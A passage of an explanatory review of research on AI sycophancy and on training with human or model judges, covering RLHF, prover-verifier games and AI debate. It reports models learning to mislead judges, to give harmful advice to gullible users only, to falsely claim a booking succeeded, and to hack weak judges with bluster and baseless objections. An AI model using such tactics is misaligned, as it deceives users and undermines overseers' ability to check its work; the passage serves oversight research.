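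This complicates relying on expert judges. The engineer is better able than the manager to catch the model's mistakes, but the model may be more likely to go along with the engineer's mistakes than with the manager's. Llama 2's tendency to abandon correct answers with apparently educated users also suggests this.

Rank doesn't always add pressure, though. Zhu and colleagues also repeated the same objection to GPT-4o's correct answers for ten turns. GPT-4o changed its answer at some point in 22.7% of cases when the speaker simply disagreed, but in only 8.3% when the speaker claimed to be a senior physician. The reason for the difference is unclear.

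### When yielding is rational

One defense of these models is that a specialist's opinion is evidence. People defer to specialists too, and a medical system that ignored specialists would probably be worse. How far a model can reasonably defer depends on how reliable the specialist is and how confident the model was beforehand.

Suppose a question has five possible answers, and a model gives A a probability of 70% and each of the others 7.5%. An adviser says B. The adviser is right with probability *r*, and is otherwise equally likely to choose any of the four wrong answers. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each answer by the chance that the adviser would say B if that answer were correct. The model should therefore prefer B to A if

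0.075 × *r* > 0.70 × (1 − *r*) / 4, or *r* > 0.70.

Under these assumptions, the model should switch if the adviser's reliability exceeds the model's own confidence. An adviser who is right 90% of the time raises the probability of B to about 74%. A student who is right half the time raises it to about 24%, so the model should keep A but with less confidence. If B is a tempting mistake, the adviser's opinion is weaker evidence. For instance, if every adviser who gets the question wrong says B when the answer is A, the reliability needed to justify switching rises from 70% to about 90%.

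In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By this standard, much of GPT-4o's deference to specialists looks reasonable. It got 71.4% of the medical questions right without advice, and a real specialist might well do better. The clinicians in the experiment endorsed wrong answers by design, but GPT-4o saw each case separately and couldn't learn that they were unreliable.

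Other results are harder to defend. Correct answers from medical students made GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 less accurate. With five options, guessing is right 20% of the time, so an endorsement from anyone who does better than that should make an answer more likely. However, the drops were only about 10 and 13 questions, so they may be partly noise. GPT-4o also switched to the answers of physicians from the United States in 6.4% of cases and physicians from Cameroon in 4.3%. That looks like prejudice, although the questions resembled US licensing exams, which US physicians might know better.

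GPT-4o changed its answers much more often when given reasons than when someone merely claimed authority. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write justifications for wrong answers, and later presented them to GPT-4o as a clinician's view. It abandoned 31.2% of its correct answers after reading one, compared with 1.2% when someone named a wrong answer without giving a reason and 3.8% when that person also claimed authority. It corrected 93.5% of its mistakes after reading valid explanations. GPT-4o therefore responded strongly to arguments but was not good at telling sound ones from unsound ones.

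### Telling deference from flattery

Deference and flattery can lead to the same answer, so to tell them apart, researchers need to vary something that should affect only one of them. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. They took questions the models could answer correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the claim more often when its source was said to have a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

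The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how much the models agreed with users. That is decent evidence against deliberate flattery, since a model that agreed to please users might be expected to agree less in private. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreement, because a model that learned in training to agree with users might keep doing so even when no user will see the answer. In both conditions, the researchers told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have discouraged flattery even when the user could see the answer.

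The models did follow unsupported claims more often when they came from the user than from a neutral third party, which suggests flattery. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a measure of sycophancy. It compares the probabilities a model gives when it sees no one's opinion, an unnamed person's opinion, and the user's opinion. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of success, 58% when an unnamed person predicts success, and 70% when the user does. The first 8 points could be a reasonable response to evidence, while the other 12 would count as sycophancy.

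Atwell and colleagues found sycophantic shifts when models forecast how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The comparison isn't perfect, since a user who predicts the outcome of their own negotiation may know more than a stranger does. The researchers therefore also checked whether a model's final probability followed from its other stated probabilities by Bayes' rule. This check works even when nobody knows the right answer. It also accounts for cases where a model normally reacts too little to evidence and sycophancy happens to move its final probability closer to the rational one.

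Making models less sycophantic may also make them harder to correct. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had first got wrong, so Opus's low rate means that it rejected many valid corrections. It adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions against sycophancy also reduced both justified and unjustified changes of answer.

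The two tendencies seem to depend on some of the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In two small open models, the researchers set 1,000 weights to zero, chosen only to suppress sycophancy. The models then also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources, though their general abilities remained largely intact. Making the patch-writing model more stubborn might therefore stop it from accepting the engineer's corrections as well as the engineer's mistakes.

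### Novices who start with a mistake

A model that ignored a user's rank could still serve novices worse, because novices give it more mistakes to agree with. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 exam questions, with and without short additions that a student might write, such as "Is it" followed by one of the answers. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, the model most affected, fell by as much as 15 points when the student mentioned only wrong answers and rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right one. Larger models were steadier, with GPT-4.1 changing its answer to one the student had mentioned in 6.2% of cases and GPT-4o in 4.4%.

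A student who usually guesses right would therefore get better answers than one who usually guesses wrong, even if the model inferred nothing about either student. Tests that change only a reader's profile would miss this difference.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied how such agreement affects people. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two prediction programs, each with four planted errors. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots began with a hidden step that used the solutions to identify the student's misconceptions. One was then instructed to be sycophantic, while the other had no such instruction and usually corrected the misconceptions.

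The researchers scored the repairs on a scale where 0% was the original program's performance and 100% was that of a fully repaired one. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. They brought misconceptions to the two chatbots about equally often and relied on them to a similar degree, but spent significantly more time following bad advice from the sycophantic one.

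Only 7 of the 24 students noticed a difference related to sycophancy, and on average they rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. Some who noticed a difference blamed their own questions. One student rejected a valid warning from the corrective chatbot and gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because of it.

The performance gap would probably be smaller with ordinary chatbots, because one chatbot in the study was instructed to be sycophantic and the other was given hints derived from the solutions. Bo and colleagues also had no expert comparison group, so their results can't show how much expertise would have protected the students. They do show that novices can be poor judges of whether a system is correcting them or just agreeing with them. A manager who believed that passing tests made the patch safe might be just as satisfied with a model that confirmed this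 belief as with one that explained the problem.

### Long conversations and stored profiles

Most tests of sycophancy use short exchanges with a user the model knows nothing about. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks and send an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile, a summary of what a chatbot has learned about its user. The models responded to personal dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and another model checked whether each response suggested the person had done anything wrong.

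Memory profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the students' conversations increased it by 25%, but profiles had no significant effect. Neither profiles nor conversations made a significant difference for GPT 5.1, so the problem isn't inevitable. Llama also became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that didn't involve the students, so some of the effect may come from processing a long conversation.

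Changing position in this way is hard to defend as a rational response to evidence. A specialist's opinion about a diagnosis is relevant to whether the diagnosis is right, but a summary of someone's interests and habits is very little evidence of whether they behaved well in a particular quarrel.

Jain and colleagues also had two of the models write explanations of political topics, and asked the students how closely the explanations matched their own views. The explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. Models that get better at inferring their users' views may therefore mirror them more, unless developers prevent it.

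### Turning statements into questions

Judges can also reveal less about what they believe. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They had a model rewrite each as ten statements that differed in certainty, perspective and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 questions and statements, and two models graded the responses for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

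Responses to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. Sycophancy also increased with the certainty expressed, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced", and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

The researchers then tried turning statements into questions automatically. Sycophancy fell most when one model rewrote the statement and passed only the question to a second model. It fell less when a single model both rewrote the statement and answered the question, but still more than when the model was told not to be sycophantic. Developers could easily add such a step, and users can rephrase their statements as questions themselves.

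It is less clear that the answers also become more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's research summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, acknowledges that the topics had no clear right answer and that the researchers used artificial prompts in single exchanges. A question also gives a model no stated opinion to agree with, so a low agreement score is partly a result of the format. Rewriting an expert's statement as a neutral question also removes any sign that an expert holds the view, which is sometimes a good reason to reconsider.

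The wording of the question also matters. When Arvin's students included a wrong guess in a question, accuracy still fell. An engineer who wants the model's independent view of the patch should therefore avoid asking "The file check is fine, isn't it?" A question such as "What could an attacker upload?" gives the model less to agree with.

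## How training on a judge's approval rewards misleading arguments

A judge who asks a neutral question hides their opinion from the model for one conversation, but can't undo what the model learned in training, when earlier judges rewarded some kinds of answers more than others. If those judges tended to miss the same errors, training may have taught the model to make them.

### From approval to reward

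Suppose project managers approve or reject each message the patch-writing model writes, and a developer trains the model to write more messages like the approved ones. If the developer uses RLHF, the second model, which predicts the managers' ratings, also learns to give high ratings to messages whose flaws the managers missed.

At first, 90% of the messages resemble version A, which explains the weakness in plain words, and 10% resemble version C, which cites only test figures. The managers approve 60% of the A messages, because some of them want the weakness fixed first, and 90% of the C messages. Out of 1,000 messages, they approve 540 of type A and 90 of type C. If the model learns to reproduce the mixture of approved messages, the share of C messages rises from 10% to 14%. After ten such rounds it is about 87%, and the approval rate has risen from 63% to 86%. The developer would see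 steady improvement, although the patches are no better than before.

Training favors whatever gets higher ratings, and an error that managers never notice doesn't lower a rating. The model can therefore learn to mislead managers without intending to, or even knowing that they can't read code. The speaker in the earlier economic games calculated its best strategy in advance, but training can arrive at something similar by trial and error.

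### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human judges. They trained a small model to answer two-choice questions about long texts and argue for its answers. They trained one version with rewards from a model of how people had judged similar arguments, and another with rewards from a model of people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They also trained a small coding model and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

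They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to check each answer against the text, and ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
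| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But those programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the students wrote. This closely resembles version C, where passing tests are also the reason to trust faulty code. Models that the researchers trained on correctness instead of approval misled people far less often when the models were wrong.

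All ten programming judges could program, so the study doesn't compare lay judges with experts, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. But the results do suggest that expertise may not protect a judge who has only ten minutes.

The study has serious problems, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models never saw the texts the questions were about. The model in training saw only the beginning of each text, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learned to give answers that sounded correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

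Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, but used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the coding model, and they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

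The correction seriously weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. But a reward model that can't see the text is in much the same position as a lay judge, because it can assess only whether an argument sounds good. Restoring the text gave the reward model a way to check the argument, which a project manager often lacks. The original experiment still isn't a fair test of arguing to a lay judge, because its model usually couldn't find the right answer, while a capable model in that situation usually could.

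### Which stage of training makes models persuasive?

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that RLHF encourages misleading language. It compared a model before and after this training. Afterward, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, as in Version C.

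*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) found no such contribution from preference training. The researchers had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues and measured how far their opinions moved. They began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasively. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds much more than the other.

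Imitating persuasive arguments made the model more persuasive than the conspiracy training alone had (d = 0.30, a fairly small effect). The preference pairs added almost nothing (d = 0.03, not significant). This resembles Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that open models had become sycophantic before preference training began.

Dalmiere and colleagues' results don't show that training on approval is harmless. They used a fixed set of existing arguments, so no one rated the model's own texts and fed those ratings back into training. In the patch example, version C takes over because of that repeated feedback. They also measured whether readers changed their opinions on questions such as whether to keep the penny, not whether readers accepted errors. Their results show that a model can learn to persuade without any judge rewarding it, so a developer who stopped using approval ratings wouldn't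 necessarily get a less persuasive model.

### A model that learned to tell users apart

In the studies described so far, training changed how a model argued with everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can also teach a model to treat people differently from one another. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

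In one setting, simulated users discussed personal problems with a therapy chatbot. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Background notes suggested that the first group was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the second was independent. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while still advising the others properly. This happened even when the notes didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in them distinguished the two groups.

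This result matters more for tailoring than Wen and colleagues' result because a single model learned to tell its judges apart without being instructed to. Harmful advice would have lost approval from 98% of users and sensible advice would have lost it from the other 2%, so the model could get the highest possible reward only by sorting them.

The groups differed in gullibility, not expertise, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers. Still, the same process should work with any difference between judges that affects their ratings and that the model can detect. Language models can often detect expertise, though not reliably. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on ratings from both lay and expert judges to see whether it learns to distinguish between them.

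Behavior aimed at so few people is also hard to find. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests didn't contain the cues that set off the behavior.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training, even when it made up 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having a second model filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but it backfired in a setting where a chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking system failed without users seeing it. The unfiltered chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with the filter learned to talk users out of booking.

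### Rewarding arguments that a weaker judge can check

Another approach is to reward a persuasive argument only if its conclusion is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to answer grade-school math problems correctly. It became accurate, but people given 45 seconds per solution found its work increasingly hard to check.

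They then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds. The prover earned the most reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, as long as they were correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. At the start of each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, including wrong ones it had scored highly.

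Over the training rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find ways to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people got better and faster at judging its solutions, even though the only judge in training was a small model. This is encouraging for lay judges because it suggests that developers could make arguments easier for people to check without collecting ratings from them.

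The sneaky role in effect builds the wrong-answer test into training, because it shows how the same model argues when its answer is wrong. But the researchers needed to know the right answers in advance, and nobody knows them for many of the questions where people most need oversight. The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

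The method also produced a prover that made subtler errors. People were less likely to spot them in later rounds, although this result came from a pilot study that the researchers describe as flawed. And the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only on correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. This made solutions easier to follow without reducing accuracy, but the researchers haven't yet tested it with people.

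### Adding an opponent

Debate is one way to help a judge when nobody knows the right answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to debate made judges more accurate. But the judges couldn't see the text under discussion, so they lacked information rather than expertise.

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a test without hidden texts. In RLAIF, a model, rather than people, supplies the ratings. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used known answers only to measure the results.

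When the model faced the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to use authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers based the reward on the known answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which helps developers who don't know the right answers and so can't tell when to stop training.

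The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The model then learned to fool the judge faster. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the stronger judge. However, both sides relied heavily on bluster, and the critic sometimes made false accusations.

Kenton and colleagues warn that a model trained through debate will probably learn to hack its judge unless developers restrict the players. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but a short limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error, especially to lay judges, who often need longer explanations. The researchers also told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack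 them anyway because doing so earned reward.

Kenton and colleagues report that in a related experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also used math problems and a weaker judge, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with baseless objections. They consider their own experiment more realistic because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training. Still, a critic rewarded for objecting has to invent an objection whenever a solution is correct, so baseless objections may be a bigger problem when the system is usually right.

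It is also unclear whether true arguments have much of an advantage with a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

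The models seem to have learned something fairly general about their judges. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems and found that the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, among judges from the same model family, training led to hacking faster when the judge was weaker. But the models didn't seem to be exploiting the weak judges' poor arithmetic, because arithmetic slips were about as common under weak judges as under strong ones. A model may therefore learn tactics that work on most judges who can't check an argument, without learning what any particular judge doesn't know.

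### Would a mixture of lay and expert judges help?

Developers could also add engineers to the managers who rate the patch messages. Suppose engineers approve 60% of A messages, as managers do, but only 30% of C messages. The model's average approval rate then depends on the mixture of judges and on whether it can tell them apart:

| Managers among the judges | A to everyone | C to everyone | C to managers, A to engineers |
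|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 78% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 60% | 42% | 66% |
| 2% | 60% | 31.2% | 60.6% |

Adding engineers works if the model can't tell the judges apart. Once engineers make up more than half of the judges, version A gets more approval than version C, so training favors it. If the model can tell them apart, sending C to managers and A to engineers gets the most approval, however many engineers the developer adds. When 2% of the judges are managers, the advantage over sending A to everyone is only 0.6 points, but the experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that a model can still learn from such a small group.

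Training with a mixture of judges could therefore remove the incentive to mislead, or it could teach the model to tell the judges apart, depending on what information the model has about them. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. This protection weakens if raters also write the questions, since the wording can reveal how much a rater knows. It disappears when developers train on users' own ratings, because the user is then the judge.

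The simplest safeguard is probably to choose the rater at random, regardless of whom the message is written for. The model could still write plainly for a manager, but the manager's lack of training would no longer predict who would rate the message. In this example, at least half of the raters would have to be engineers, and hiring that large a share of experts would be expensive in fields like medicine. Even with random raters, a model may keep general beliefs about its judges. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to believe that automatic graders prefer double quotation marks. In one transcript, the model treated this preference as an instruction, although nothing in the prompt described a grader.

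Engineers can't easily tell whether a manager will understand a message, so a developer might require approval from both an engineer and a manager. If their decisions were independent, version A would pass 36% of the time and version C 27%. That slightly favors version A, the honest message, and the gap would widen if managers liked it better.

A cheaper option is to have managers supply the ratings and engineers check a sample. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does something similar with models, grading each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It treats a growing gap between their scores as a sign of hacking. But the stronger judge may have the same weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with reasoning judges learned to produce misleading outputs that also scored highly with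 a stronger judge and on a common benchmark. Engineers checking the sample would therefore need enough time to examine the patch itself, because the message might convince them too.

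## How lay and expert judges fare in AI debates

The developer could give the patch-writing model an opponent instead of hiring more engineers. Suppose a second model reads version C, the message with only test figures, and tells the manager, "None of those tests uploads a disguised file." The manager would probably never have thought of that, but a lay judge in a debate only needs to recognize a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out.

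Recognizing it can still be hard, because the first model could reply that the tests run 94% of the code, including the upload page. That reply and the opponent's point are both true, so the manager has to decide which one matters. An engineer would know that a test can run code without attacking it, but would also have needed the opponent less than the manager did.

None of the experiments below had lay people and experts judge the same debates, so they answer the question only indirectly.

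### When the judge lacks only the text

Debate has done best in experiments that hid a story from the judge, where it beat consultancy. Judges in those experiments often erred because they never saw the right evidence. Khan and colleagues traced most wrong verdicts in debates to the honest debater, who had usually chosen poor quotations. In consultancy, judges mostly failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. Michael and colleagues found that judges often ended debates too early, sometimes right after changing their minds, and suggested making them wait one more round.

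Another round of debate helps less when the judge has all the evidence but can't interpret it. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues had mixed results when nothing was hidden from the judge. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly, and found that it had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this.

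### Non-programmers judging code

According to *nyu code debates update postmortem*, the five non-programmers in the first pilot of the New York University trial were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. In the second pilot, which used harder code, they were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies.

With so few cases, these figures don't show that an opponent made the judges do worse. The researchers were more troubled by how well the judges did in consultancy, where a consultant arguing for a wrong answer almost never fooled a judge who couldn't program. There was hardly any successful deception for debate to prevent, so they considered the test invalid and did not count it against debate.

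One judge explained that they had worked through the code by hand, but others said they relied on how the models behaved, such as contradictions, refusals to explain a step, and a consultant that kept calling the code's logic "abstract". Another judge believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the question was phrased. A more capable model could easily be consistent and specific while defending a wrong answer, so these signs would probably stop working when judges most needed them.

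The judges also rarely used their search engine. Several searched for a single variable name, not realizing that programmers choose them freely. The researchers point out that, without outside information, a dishonest model could invent consistent rules for how Python works. A reader of the postmortem suggested asking both models what to search for.

### Judges with different beliefs

In their COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate works for people who start with different views. Their 68 judges assessed 121 factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could ask it questions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

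| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

The headline result is that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Skeptics were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that is not statistically significant. Compared with their own first answers, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The gap for mainstream judges is so large mainly because consultancy made them less accurate.

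In the published counts for consultancy, 86% of mainstream judges' final answers were correct when the consultant was right, but only 29% were correct when it was wrong. For skeptics, the figures were 82% and 47%. Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant more, which raised their accuracy slightly when it was right and lowered it much more when it was wrong.

Having an opponent in the debate made mainstream judges less likely to abandon a correct answer. They did so in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. The experiment shows that debate can work about equally well for people who disagree, but it provides little evidence about people who know different amounts, because the two groups were about equally accurate at the start.

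### People who know little about the topic

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for their October 2026 experiment on unfamiliar science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft (the correct answer) or only supported exploratory research. Some judges chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other judges had a consultancy with a single copy instead of a debate.

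Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The judges started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had merely confused them all into guessing. Only the last 7.6 points of the gain go beyond that, and with roughly 90 judges they could be due to chance. A second group read debates and then discussed them with other people. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. That gain wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons, but it is harder to explain by guessing. Debate probably helps people like these, though about four in ten still ended up with the wrong answer.

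The judges had some sense of when they were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were correct, but only 27.6% of judges were that confident. A developer could perhaps accept the confident verdicts and send the other cases to an expert, but the expert would still have to judge most of the cases.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about as good as guessing. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%.

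Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models probably knew many of the facts already. They had also been instructed to hold their false beliefs, so some may have kept them to follow the instructions, not because the debate failed to persuade them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about how real beliefs change, but they are still a good reason not to assume that what works for human judges works for models.

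### Debaters who don't know their judge

The debaters in that experiment could not tailor their arguments to a judge's beliefs, because Carro and colleagues recorded those beliefs but never disclosed them to the debaters. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the debaters didn't receive descriptions of the human judges either, although a judge's questions may have revealed something about the judge. The gains in both experiments therefore came from debates in which neither side was told whom it had to convince.

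This gap is serious because, in the patch example, the model writes version C precisely because the manager can't read code. Evidence that an opponent protects people from arguments written for everyone doesn't show that it would protect them from arguments tailored to them.

Rahman and colleagues tested tailoring with simulated judges. GPT-4o played the people from the human study, using descriptions of their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Tailoring apparently did not make these judges less accurate. They were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters knew nothing about them and 78.5% when the debaters had read the descriptions.

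But both debaters had the same description of the judge. One could use it to explain the truth better and the other to mislead, so the effects might cancel out. GPT-4o may also have made little use of the descriptions, or played its characters in a way that real people wouldn't recognize. A harder test would describe the judge only to the debater defending the wrong answer. That would also be closer to ordinary use, where a chatbot may have months of conversations with its user, while a critic brought in to check one answer has none.

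### Winning through style

A debater can sway judges without knowing anything about them. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to emphasize the first information the judge had heard.

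The changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The estimate for jargon alone was 7.2 points. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified the rewritten side. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing the techniques may have helped them resist. Judges who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased, since they answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict.

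Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If speaking order caused this gap, its effect would be much larger than that of the rewriting. However, there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier to judge.

The experiment is more seriously limited as a test of debate because the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent never had a chance to point out that a term was empty or that an argument was a fallacy. The results show that style can influence a judge who hears both sides, but not that it would still do so if the opponent exposed it. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical use of jargon might have less effect.

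### Objections that a judge can check

Whether exposing a trick helps depends on how the judge responds to the objection. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined this with AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or object, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

An earlier trial by Elasky and Nakasako, with smaller models, found no meaningful benefit from debate. But in a June 2026 update, Elasky and colleagues reported results for eight combinations of models and tasks in code, logic and mathematics. In five combinations, accuracy was 2.5 to 10.9 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The other three showed no clear difference.

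Debate seemed to help only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. Some judges, including gpt-oss-20B, merely summarized the objections. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% when a critic was present.

Elasky and colleagues describe a case in which a critic helped the judge reach the right verdict. A program had to reject impossible requests. The proposer's version rejected a request only if a certain total was less than the number of items, *n*, but the total actually had to be at least 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the program. When the critic gave a counterexample with three items and a total of 3, where the minimum is 5, the judge worked through it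 and rejected the program.

In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was zero. The judge made a table that seemed to check this, but the table relied on a special rule for zero that the program didn't contain. The judge then confidently approved the program.

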